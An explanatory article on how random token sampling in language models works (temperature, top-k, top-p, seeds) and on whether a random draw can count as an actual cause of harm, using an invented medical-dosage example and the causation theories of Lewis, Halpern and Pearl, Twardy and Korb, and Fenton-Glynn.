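# Stochastic token sampling as a cause of harmful language-model outputs

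## How does chance enter a language model's output?

Stochastic token sampling is the usual way to generate text from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Because the pick is random, the same model can answer a question correctly one time and give a dangerous answer the next. If someone acts on the dangerous answer and comes to harm, an investigator has to work out what part chance played. This requires some philosophy of causation and some statistics, and depends throughout on how the software works.

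Take an invented case. A patient asks a medical assistant, which runs on a language model, how many tablets of a medicine are safe in a day. The correct answer is 4. The reply begins "The safe maximum per day is", and at that point the model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.97, "8" a probability of 0.02 and "2" a probability of 0.01. An answer of "2" would be overcautious and harmless, while "8" is dangerous. The sampler picks "8", the patient takes eight tablets and comes to harm. (A real model would also spread a sliver of probability over the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. The example leaves them out.)

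### From scores to probabilities

The network and the sampler are separate things, and it's easy to lose sight of this because people say "the model said 8". *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) puts the point bluntly: neural language models "are not inherently generative". What the network produces is a score for each token, a plain number that can be negative. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

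$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can change without changing the network. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities. In the tablet case, the score of "4" is about 3.88 higher than the score of "8", because the ratio of their probabilities, 0.97 to 0.02, is 48.5, or about $e^{3.88}$.

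*Decoding Decoded* (2024) traces sampling with a temperature to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985. The temperature changes the odds of one token against another. At temperature 1 the odds of "4" against "8" are 48.5 to 1, and at temperature $\tau$ they are $48.5^{1/\tau}$ to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, to about 2,352 to 1, and doubling it to 2 takes their square root, about 7 to 1.

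Each token's probability at temperature $\tau$ is its original figure raised to the power $1/\tau$, divided by the sum of all three figures raised to that power. For "8", this gives 0.0004 / (0.9409 + 0.0004 + 0.0001), or about 0.0004, at temperature 0.5, and 0.1414 / (0.9849 + 0.1414 + 0.1), or about 0.115, at temperature 2.

| Setting | "4" (correct) | "8" (dangerous) | "2" (overcautious) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
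| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.803 | 0.115 | 0.082 |

The top row needs a word of explanation. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats the setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, and *DiffSampling* (2025) describes it as what sampling degenerates into when the temperature reaches zero. In the example it always gives "4". (Real systems can vary a little even at temperature 0, for reasons that have to do with the arithmetic on the servers.)

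The network's scores are identical in all four rows. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the dangerous answer about 270 times as likely without changing anything the model has learned about medicines.

### Cutting off the tail

Greedy decoding never prints "8", but people use other methods partly because always taking the likeliest token tends to produce dull, repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that methods which aim for the most probable output gave badly degenerate text even with GPT-2 Large, a leading model of its day. That is old evidence about a weak model, and it concerns open-ended writing more than short factual answers. A more general drawback is that greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can miss a very probable continuation that begins with a less probable token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points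 this out, and adds that greedy decoding is still widely used.

A sampler that draws from the full list of tokens will sooner or later pick an unsuitable one. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but there are thousands of them, and their probabilities add up. Two common remedies shorten the list before sampling.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and sets the rest to zero. In the notation of *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the new probability of a token that stays is

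$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is its old probability and $Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that stay, so that the new figures again add up to 1. With $k = 1$ this is greedy decoding. With $k = 2$ the tablet example keeps "4" and "8", and the chance of "8" rises slightly, from 0.02 to 0.02/0.99, or about 0.0202.

A fixed $k$ throws out good words at positions where hundreds would do, and it can let in bad ones where only one word makes sense. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced as nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens it keeps. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$, then rescales their probabilities as before.

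With $p = 0.95$, only "4" survives in the tablet example, so the model can't output the dangerous "8". But thresholds in practice can be much looser. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traces some degraded answers to bugs in the sampling step, says that the company's Claude models typically use 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99, "4" and "8" together just reach the threshold, so the cut removes the harmless mistake, "2", and makes "8" slightly more likely than before. At 0.999, all three tokens stay. Anthropic says the cut is meant to avoid nonsensical output, but "8" is a fluent answer to the question. Both methods select tokens by how probable they are, regardless of how much harm they would do.

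An operator can also target a single token. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* documents a setting that adds a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling, and a value of −100 should effectively ban the token. Banning "8" would have protected this patient, but it would also have stopped the assistant from telling anyone to take a tablet at 8 o'clock.

An investigator needs to know who controls these settings, and that has changed. The same OpenAI page lists a temperature between 0 and 2 for the models that accept one. GPT-5 accepted only the default of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. It also tells them to remove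 the request for token probabilities, so an outsider can't directly read off a figure like 0.02. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise says to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google deprecated all three starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and suggests that developers who want more deterministic output use written instructions, which implies that the output still varies. With models like these, any choice of temperature is made by the company that runs the model, not by the clinic that built the assistant.

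### The random pick

Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns each number into the next to produce a series that looks random. A toy version multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, and dividing each of those by 16 gives fractions between 0 and 1: 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Starting from 7 again gives the same series. Real generators use far larger numbers, but their starting number, called the seed, also determines every value that follows.

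To turn such a fraction into a token, the sampler can lay the tokens out along a line from 0 to 1, each with a stretch as long as its probability. In the tablet example "4" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.97, "8" takes 0.97 to 0.99, and "2" takes the remainder. The generator supplies its next number, and the sampler prints the token in whose stretch the number falls. Suppose that for the patient the number was 0.98. That number is the noise value at this position in the text. (Some samplers use a whole set of noise values at each position, and there are other rules that give the same probabilities.)

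According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the seed is random by default, so two people who send the same question will normally get different random draws. A developer can fix the seed to get the same response on a best-effort basis, but a match isn't guaranteed.

The seed and the number of earlier draws determined that 0.98 would come up, so it is somewhat odd to call this chance. The figure of 0.02 still means that, of all the seeds the system might have started from, about one in fifty leads to "8" at this position. Nobody involved knew which kind of seed the patient would get or picked the seed with the patient in mind.

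### Each pick becomes input

A single pick yields a single token. The software then appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which computes fresh scores for the next position. The loop runs until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Wang and colleagues write as

$$P(w_{1:T} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

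where $W_0$ is the prompt, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the reply. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it.

So a pick also affects the text after it. Once "8" is in the text, the network computes probabilities for the continuation of a sentence that gives eight tablets as the safe maximum, and the likely continuations fit that claim, such as advice to spread the eight over the day. A model can still go on to print a correction, though it doesn't in the tablet example. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that this is one reason the company's tests missed the faults described there.

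Unlikely picks are common in long replies. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens and the most probable token has a probability of 0.999 at every position. The chance that the sampler takes the top token all 500 times is $0.999^{500}$, or about 0.61. Roughly four replies in ten would therefore contain at least one token that wasn't the most probable, and nearly all of these picks would be harmless changes of wording. Finding an improbable token in a harmful reply is therefore only weak evidence that sampling caused the harm.

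### Tendencies and single occasions

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "8" almost six times as likely. This is a general tendency over a long run of patients, and it would hold even if no patient ever came to harm. The claim "the draw of 0.98 caused this patient's injury" is about a single event. Philosophers call an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion an actual cause.

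A temperature setting's tendency to cause or prevent harm may not match what happens in a single case. Suppose the operator had lowered the temperature to 0.5 as a precaution and the model had still produced "8", as it would in about one answer in 2,350. The harm would have occurred even though a low temperature tends to prevent it. Or suppose the operator had set the temperature to 2 and the patient had got "4". The setting would have been reckless, but nobody would have been injured. Figures like those in the table describe tendencies, so a conclusion about one patient requires further argument.

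Asking what happens if someone changes a setting and runs the system again is also different from asking what would have happened in an earlier run if the setting had been different. The answer to the first question is a probability (at temperature 0.5, "8" has a 0.0004 chance of coming up), while the answer to the second is the particular token that run would have produced.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a question about a favourite colour. The original reply is that the favourite colour is blue, followed by "It is the color of the sea." If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model continues from there, in their illustration it thanks the user for asking and asks for the user's own favourite. But rerunning the model from "blue" also gives a new ending, so the new ending after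 "purple" is little evidence of what changing the colour did. The change could come entirely from new random draws. Isolating the effect of the colour requires knowing how the original reply would have continued with "purple" and the same random draws. In their illustration, that continuation is "It is the color of lavender." They note that reusing the seed isn't enough, because the edited start of the reply now counts as input. This changes the number of input tokens, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions in the text.

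To state the second kind of question precisely, one needs to write the noise down as a quantity with a value. A structural causal model does this. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from its causes and from noise. Leaving aside the special cases for the end of the text, Chatzi and colleagues describe the token loop with three:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1})$$
$$T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$
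$$S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

In the first equation, $f_D$ is the network together with the softmax. It takes $S_{i-1}$, the text so far including the prompt, and returns $D_i$, the list of probabilities. In the second, $f_T$ is the sampler's rule, which takes those probabilities and the noise values $U_i$ and returns the token $T_i$. The third appends the token to the text. Once the prompt is given, the noise values are the only source of randomness, so fixing them makes the equations produce the same reply every time.

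An intervention overwrites one of these variables or equations and leaves the others as they are, such as by swapping a token or lowering the temperature inside $f_D$. Running the changed equations with fresh noise shows what could happen if the system ran again with that change. A counterfactual makes the same change but keeps the original run's noise values, which shows what would have happened in that run. For the patient, the noise value was 0.98. At temperature 0.5, the stretch for "4" runs from 0 to about 0.9995, which includes 0.98, so the assistant would have printed "4". This result assumes that the sampler lays its tokens along a line in the order above. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different sampling rules can produce identical token probabilities but different counterfactual outcomes.

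Three questions remain about the patient's case. Was the draw of 0.98 a cause of the harm, given that it could lead to "8" only because the model had assigned "8" some probability? What would the assistant have printed otherwise, and does "otherwise" mean with a different draw, a lower temperature or a different prompt? Is a model that gives "8" a probability of 0.02 at this point defective, or was the model sound and the draw unlucky?

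## Can a chance event be an actual cause?

The printed "8" is the most obvious candidate for a cause of the patient's harm. Whether the random draw behind it is also a cause is a separate question. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which an event passes if the harm would not have occurred without it. Hitchcock, in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, calls this relation counterfactual dependence. The "8" passes because without it the patient would have read "4" or "2", taken at most four tablets and stayed well.

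### When a backup was waiting

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same result. Philosophers call this preemption, and their standard example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. The but-for test therefore implies that her throw didn't cause the bottle to break, which is plainly wrong, because her rock was the one that hit it.

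The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by using structural causal models. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, write the bottle story as three equations:

$$SH = ST \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

Each variable is 1 if the event it stands for happens and 0 if it doesn't. $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for their hits, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. The middle equation means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit.

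Halpern's 2015 version of the definition has three conditions for $X = x$ to be an actual cause of $Y = y$:

1. Both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they keep the values they actually had and $X$ takes a different value, $Y$ changes.
3. The cause contains no superfluous part. This matters only when the candidate is several events joined together.

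Under the second condition, Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's rock didn't in fact hit, so we can hold $BH$ at 0 while removing Suzy's throw. Neither rock then hits, and the bottle survives. No similar choice makes Billy's throw a cause, because the bottle shatters with or without it as long as Suzy's rock hits. The tablet case has no backup to hold fixed, so the definition gives the same answer as the but-for test.

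### Causes that guarantee nothing

The equations so far have been deterministic, but real patients are less predictable. Suppose that a patient who reads "8" takes eight tablets with probability 0.8, and that taking eight causes harm with probability 0.5. Anyone who takes fewer has a 0.001 chance of the same harm from some other source. A patient who reads "8" then has about a 0.4 chance of harm, compared with 0.001 for one who reads "4" or "2".

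Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, explains why the deterministic definition fails for these numbers. The definition requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause, but here it might have happened anyway. The 2005 version also requires that the effect would still have happened with the cause in place and the backups removed. That requirement fails too, because about six in ten patients who read "8" come to no harm.

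One could conclude that chance outcomes have no causes. The same question, model and temperature lead to "4" in 97 of 100 runs. Before sampling, the patient's chance of harm was only about 0.009 (0.02 × 0.4 plus 0.98 × 0.001). If those conditions could also have left the patient healthy, it seems odd to say that they caused the injury.

The argument depends on the assumption that a cause must guarantee its effect, which there are good reasons to reject. Smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out. Fenton-Glynn gives the example of bombarding an unstable atom with neutrons, which can make the atom more likely to decay within a given time. If it does decay, one can reasonably call the bombardment an actual cause, even though the atom might have decayed without it. In *Probabilistic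 Actual Causation*, Fenton-Glynn also describes a case inspired by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone puts a lump of uranium next to a Geiger counter that someone else has wired to a bomb. By chance, enough atoms decay in a short time to set off the bomb. The person who put the uranium there could not reasonably deny causing the explosion on the grounds that the atoms might not have decayed.

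The objection is right that the question, the model and the temperature don't explain why this run gave "8" when the run before it gave "4", since they were the same in both. They can still all be among the causes of the "8". This fits Fenton-Glynn's treatment of "rather than" claims, in which one prompt rather than another causes "8" rather than "4" only if the first prompt makes "8" more probable than the second does, and the second makes "4" more probable than the first does. The prompt was identical in the two runs, so it can't meet this condition.

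Software raises its own difficulty, because Fenton-Glynn requires the probabilities in the model to be objective chances. In the bomb example they come from quantum physics, but the tablet example's 0.02 comes from a pseudorandom generator whose seed had already determined the outcome. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, an earlier paper by the same philosopher, is sympathetic to the view that there can be genuine chances between 0 and 1 even where the underlying process is deterministic. On that view, 0.02 qualifies as an objective chance. Anyone who disagrees can move all the randomness into variables outside the system and then apply the deterministic definition, as Halpern suggests and Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) describe in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*. Chatzi and colleagues' noise values are outside variables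 of this kind.

### Why raising the chance isn't the same as causing

If causes don't guarantee their effects, perhaps they make them more probable:

$$P(E \mid do(C)) > P(E \mid do(\text{not } C))$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, not an observation. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The "8" satisfies this inequality, with 0.4 on the left and 0.001 on the right.

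However, the inequality is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a version of the Suzy and Billy example in which Suzy's throws hit the bottle half the time and Billy's nine times in ten. Billy lets Suzy go first and plans to throw only if she doesn't, but there is a 0.1 chance that he does the opposite. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle.

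- Without her throw, the chance of a broken bottle would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- With it, the chance was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545. (The 0.95 is the chance that at least one rock hits if both throw.)

Suzy's throw kept a better thrower from throwing, which lowered the chance that the bottle would break, but her throw still broke it.

Now suppose they throw at the same moment, and Suzy hits but Billy misses. Billy's throw raised the chance of breakage from 0.5, with Suzy throwing alone, to 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, yet his rock broke nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls an event like Billy's throw a fizzler.

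### Lewis: a much lower chance, one step at a time

David Lewis adapted his counterfactual theory of causation to chance in 1986. On this account, an event $E$ depends causally on an event $C$ if both occurred, $E$ had chance $x$ at the time of $C$, and without $C$ its chance at that time would have been at most $y$, where $x$ is much larger than $y$. Glynn notes that Lewis wanted $x$ to exceed $y$ "by a large factor". For the "8" the factor is about 400, so the harm depends causally on the "8".

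Suzy's throw lowered the chance that the bottle would break, so the breaking doesn't depend on her throw in this sense. Lewis therefore allows chains, so that $C$ causes $E$ if a series of events leads from $C$ to $E$ and each event depends on the one before. Here the intermediate event is Suzy's rock being in mid-flight after Billy has decided not to throw. The rock would almost certainly not have been there without her throw, and if it hadn't been there then, nothing would have been heading for the bottle. Both steps hold, so her throw is a cause.

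However, tracing causes through chains of dependence counts too many events as causes. Suppose that a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so on this account the boulder caused the hiker's survival. Glynn also doubts that there is always an intermediate event, since a cause might lower the chance of its effect directly.

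Chains don't help with fizzlers either, because they only add causes. Requiring the chance to be "much" larger might rule out Billy's throw when it raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.95, but not if Suzy hit the bottle only one time in a hundred. His throw would then have raised the chance from 0.01 to about 0.9, and it would still have missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis acknowledged that the theory has trouble with non-causes that raise the chance of an outcome.

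### Twardy and Korb: following the active path

A different approach is to look at the route by which the cause might have worked. Twardy and Korb, in *Actual causation by probabilistic active paths*, run two tests, with a threshold $\varepsilon$ for how big a difference has to be to matter:

$$|P(e \mid do(c, b')) - P(e \mid do(c', b'))| > \varepsilon$$
$$|P(e \mid do(c, b)) - P(e \mid do(c, b'))| \le \varepsilon$$

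Here $e$ is the effect, $c$ is the candidate cause and $c'$ is its alternative. The background is everything off the route under study. Its actual setting is $b$, and $b'$ is the setting chosen for the test, which can be the same as $b$. The first line requires the cause to make a difference in the chosen background. The second requires that switching backgrounds makes no real difference by itself, so that something can't be made to count as a cause just by choosing a convenient background.

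They also check the route with what they call soft interventions, which give a variable a set of probabilities instead of a fixed value. They restore the variables along the route to the probabilities those variables had with the cause in place, and the chance of the effect must not change.

The "8" passes the test. The first difference is about 0.4, and the second is zero because nothing in the background needs altering. Suzy's throw also passes if we hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw.

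The weakness of soft interventions is that they restore each step's probabilities but ignore what actually happened at that step. Fenton-Glynn shows this with a story in which two gang bosses each order their own gunman to kill a police chief. The first boss's gunman has a 0.9 chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 0.5 chance of killing. Neither gunman shoots, and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. If we hold fixed that the second gunman didn't shoot, the first boss's order raised the chance of death from nearly 0 to 0.45. Resetting the first gunman's chance of shooting to 0.9 changes nothing, since it was already 0.9. The order therefore counts as relevant to the death, even though the first gunman never fired.

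Twardy and Korb also count factors that make the outcome less likely as causes. In one version of the boulder story, a hiker who ducks has a 0.8 probability of surviving if the boulder falls and is certain to survive if it doesn't. They accept the falling boulder as an actual cause of survival, and see the phrase "survived despite the boulder" as support. This would be awkward in an investigation, because if the assistant had printed a correction after the "8", and the patient had read it and taken eight tablets anyway, the correction would count as a cause of the harm.

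### Fenton-Glynn: the cause together with what followed

Fenton-Glynn's own definition puts back what actually happened. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $Y = y$ if one can divide the other variables into two groups, $W$ and $Z$, so that

$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x,\ W=w,\ Z'=z')) > P(Y=y \mid do(X=x',\ W=w))$$

for every selection $Z'$ of variables from $Z$, including the empty one.

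The right-hand side is the baseline, the probability of the effect if the candidate cause had taken its other value, $x'$. $W$ contains the variables held fixed, such as a backup that never came into play, and $w$ stands for their actual values. (Fenton-Glynn's full version also allows other values.) $Z$ contains the steps between cause and effect. The left-hand side is the probability of the effect with the cause in place and any selection of those steps fixed as they actually turned out, written $z'$. This probability must stay above the baseline for every selection. If the process stopped partway, including the step where it stopped lowers the left-hand side to the baseline or below, and the candidate does not count as a cause.

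Suzy's chance-lowering throw is a cause because it raises the bottle's chance of breaking when Billy's throw is in $W$, at its actual value of 0. With Billy not throwing, the chance is 0.5 if Suzy throws and 0.01 if she doesn't, since in the encyclopedia's example the bottle might break anyway.

To test whether Billy's throw is a cause when he misses, we hold fixed Suzy's throw and her hit, and put Billy's hit in $Z$. If both throw, Suzy hits and Billy misses, the chance that the bottle breaks is 0.95. If Suzy hits and Billy doesn't throw, it is 0.9505, slightly higher because the encyclopedia's example includes a tiny chance that Billy's rock hits without his throwing it. The first probability isn't greater than the second, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

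For the "8", $W$ can be empty. Let $x$ be "8", let $x'$ be "4", and let $Z$ contain the number of tablets the patient took. The baseline chance of harm is 0.001. The chance is higher both with only the "8" in place (0.4) and with the number of tablets also set to eight (0.5).

Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on the alternative $x'$ it is compared with. Fenton-Glynn describes a doctor who can give no dose, one dose or two, with chances of recovery of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not. In the tablet case, "4" and "2" are equally safe, so the verdict is the same whichever is used as $x'$.

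Engineers have begun to use this definition. Rafieioskouei and colleagues built a program that searches for causes of safety violations in random systems, and tested it on two standard control problems and a simulated F-16 autopilot. Their version can fail to count a rare event as a cause. In a worked example about a car that fails to climb out of a valley, they compare 0.345 with 0.15, and each figure includes the 0.5 chance of reaching the relevant state. If a token had a probability of only 0.02, including that probability would greatly lower its figure. If the background risk of harm were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the comparison for "8" would be about 0.008 against 0.0098, and "8" would not count as a cause even though its presence in the text makes harm about forty times as likely.

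### A backup model and an unread email

Both problem cases can arise in an ordinary deployment. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends each question to its main model and uses a cheaper backup model only if the main one doesn't respond in time. The main model gives "8" a probability of 0.02, as before, and the backup gives it 0.2. The main model responds in time and outputs "8", and the patient is harmed.

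By Fenton-Glynn's definition, the main model's answering was a cause of the injury, even though it made harm much less likely. The chance of harm was 0.009 with the main model and would have been about 0.081 with the backup, so the developer could truthfully say that the main model made the patient safer. Concluding that it therefore can't have caused the injury would repeat the mistake of acquitting Suzy because Billy throws better. If we hold fixed that the backup stayed silent, the right comparison is between the main model's answering and no answer at all, where the chances of harm are 0.009 and 0.001. Including the printed "8" raises the first figure to 0.4.

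Lewis's chain gives the same result, but only if the middle event is "the main model's '8' appears on the screen", just as it had to be Suzy's rock in the air. "An '8' appears on the screen" doesn't work, because the main model made that event less likely. Twardy and Korb's test gives this result only with a threshold below 0.008, the difference between 0.009 and 0.001. A threshold that seems tiny for rocks and bottles can make the test miss a cause that works through a rare token.

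In a fizzler version of the single-model case, the clinic also emails the patient a second reply, sampled separately from the same model. Patients open such emails half the time. Before either reply exists, the email raises the chance that the patient will read at least one "8" from 0.02 to about 0.03 (1 − 0.98 × 0.99). Both replies come out as "8", but the patient reads the one on the screen and never opens the email.

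The email raised the chance of a dangerous reading from 0.02 to 0.03 and contained the dangerous number, but it played no part in what happened. Fenton-Glynn's inequality gives this result if the model includes a variable for whether the patient read an "8" in the email. When that variable is held at its actual value, "no", the chance is 0.02 with or without the email. If the variable is left out, the comparison is 0.03 against 0.02, and the email counts as a cause. Similarly, in the bottle case, Billy's throw counts as a cause if the model lacks variables for the two hits. An investigator who can't find out whether the patient opened the email may therefore be unable to rule it out as a cause.

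### What no theory has settled

To settle how many variables are enough, Fenton-Glynn proposes a stability condition, under which a verdict that something is a cause should still hold when an investigator adds further suitable variables. The rule is sensible, but an investigator can only add variables that someone recorded.

Some disputes concern the yes-or-no form of the question. Twardy and Korb consider a measure that passes if the count includes at least one vote in favour, where each favourable vote has a 10% chance of being miscounted. With two such votes, each raises the chance of passing by 0.09. With ten, each adds almost nothing, yet for moderate thresholds every vote still counts as a cause, because one can always imagine enough of the others voting no. They conclude that "actual cause" needs a notion of causal strength alongside it. In an earlier version of their account, *Token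 causation by probabilistic active paths* (2005), Twardy, Korb and colleagues concede that it still fails on known counterexamples because it doesn't explicitly consider causal processes. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, goes further, arguing that probabilistic theories can't satisfactorily explain why the standard techniques of causal inference work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis matches all of people's intuitions about such cases, and the intuitions may not even be consistent with one another. Lee and Bareinboim also call the problem open, mainly because of cases involving switches. In their example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light flashes whichever circuit is live. Most people would say that the switch's position didn't cause the flash. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition it did,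 because if the unused circuit is held dead, flipping the switch keeps the light dark. Under a rival definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, the switch isn't a cause, but neither is Suzy's throw a cause of the bottle breaking. (Under Beckers's later nondeterministic models, the switch is again a cause.) Lee and Bareinboim's new definition matches intuition about both the switch and the bottle, but it covers only deterministic models and single-variable causes, and it works for the bottle only if the model includes the steps between throw and breakage.

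If the clinic's backup model would certainly have printed "8" as well, the choice between the two models has the same causal structure as the light switch. Using the main model caused the harm under the Halpern–Pearl definition, but under Lee and Bareinboim's it only changed the route to a harm that would have happened anyway. The "8" that the patient read is a cause under both definitions, because changing that token to "4" while the backup prints nothing leaves the patient unharmed.

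## Is the cause the draw, the token or the temperature setting?

The "8" on the screen was a cause of the patient's harm. In an incident report, "sampling caused the harm" could refer to that "8" or to an earlier cause: the number 0.98 that the generator supplied, the seed that produced that number, or the decision to sample at a temperature above zero instead of using greedy decoding. Different people may control these causes, so it matters which one the writer means.

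Each version also needs a contrast, as the doctor's two doses did. "The temperature of 1 caused the harm" is incomplete because that setting raised the chance of "8" from 0 to 0.02 compared with greedy decoding, but lowered it from 0.115 to 0.02 compared with a temperature of 2.

### The token and its selection

The theories of Lewis, Twardy and Korb, and Fenton-Glynn all count the token's being "8" rather than "4" as a cause of the injury. But it is not a cause of the harmful reply, because it is part of that reply. Lewis's theory allows causation only between distinct events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that two events are distinct if they aren't identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. For example, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" didn't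 cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of writing the name. The "8" can cause the later advice to spread the tablets over the day, the patient's decision to take eight, and the injury.

This requirement also rules out the natural claim that the random draw caused the sampler to select "8", if "the draw" just means the sampler's selection of "8". The claim would then make an event the cause of itself. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, do let an event count as a cause of itself. They don't see this as much of a problem, but for anyone who does, they suggest requiring that it be logically consistent for the cause to occur without the effect. The sampler can't select "8" without selecting "8", so the selection would no longer count as its own cause.

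The selection can still cause later events, such as the "8" appearing on the screen. The two events are distinct, because a safety filter or a lost connection could have kept the "8" off the screen after it was selected. But only something that came before the selection can explain the selection itself.

### The number behind the token

The obvious candidate is the noise value being 0.98 rather than, say, 0.5, which would have made the sampler print "4". The noise value is distinct from the selection because 0.98 doesn't determine a token by itself. At a temperature of 0.5, the same noise value would have selected "4". Describing the event as "the number landed in the stretch for '8'" would more or less describe the selection again. The noise value also counts as the cause under Lewis's test, because the chance of "8" was 1 given 0.98 and would have been 0.02 with a fresh number in its place.

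However, the Halpern–Pearl definition can't count the noise value as a cause when the noise is an exogenous variable, as it usually is. An exogenous variable gets its value from outside the model, while an endogenous variable gets its value from the model's equations, and only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a match that sets wood on fire. Oxygen can't be a cause of the fire if the model leaves it out or treats it as exogenous, but it might well be one if the modeller includes it as an endogenous variable.

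In the equations that Chatzi and colleagues use for the token loop, the noise values $U_i$ are exogenous. That excludes 0.98 before anyone has asked what depended on it. One extra equation changes this:

$$R_i = U_i \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the number that the generator passes to the sampler. As before, $T_i$ is the token, $f_T$ is the sampler's rule and $D_i$ is the list of probabilities. The system behaves as it did before, but $R_i$ is now endogenous because it has its own equation. Changing $R_i$ from 0.98 to 0.5 with everything else fixed changes the "8" to a "4", so $R_i = 0.98$ is an actual cause of the "8".

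Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model a feature, though it can look like a trick when the claim is about a real injury. They argue that it moves the debate to which model better represents the part of the world that matters, and suggest that oxygen might be worth modelling for fires on Mount Everest. Similarly, an investigator who only wants to compare two prompts can leave the noise in the background, but one who has any doubt about the generator needs to model it. A faulty generator that returned numbers between 0.97 and 0.99 far too often would produce too many "8"s, and a model without $R_i$ could not represent the fault.

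Even if the sampler's number, 0.98, counts as a cause, it determined only the token. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that fixing the noise determines every outcome only if all the mechanisms in the model are deterministic. The patient in the example is not deterministic, so the chance of harm is only about 0.4 even when the sampler's number is held at 0.98.

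### The seed

To say that the seed caused the "8" is to compare this seed with another one. If the causal model includes the seed as an endogenous variable, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts it as a cause, because the definition requires only one alternative value that would have made a difference. If the words before the number stay the same, about 49 in 50 alternative seeds would have made a difference. The remaining one in fifty would also have led to "8", so the claim "this seed rather than that one caused the '8'" is false for them.

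The seed and the number are distinct, even though the generator's formula arithmetically determines the number from the seed. The seed was in memory first, and the computer still had to carry out the calculation, which a hardware fault could have disrupted before the number appeared.

So the seed can be a cause, but blaming it isn't much use, because nothing about it tends to produce dangerous advice. If the reply had used one more token before reaching the dose, the sampler would have taken a different number from the generator, probably one that gave "4". An operator who banned this seed would replace it with another whose effects are also unknown.

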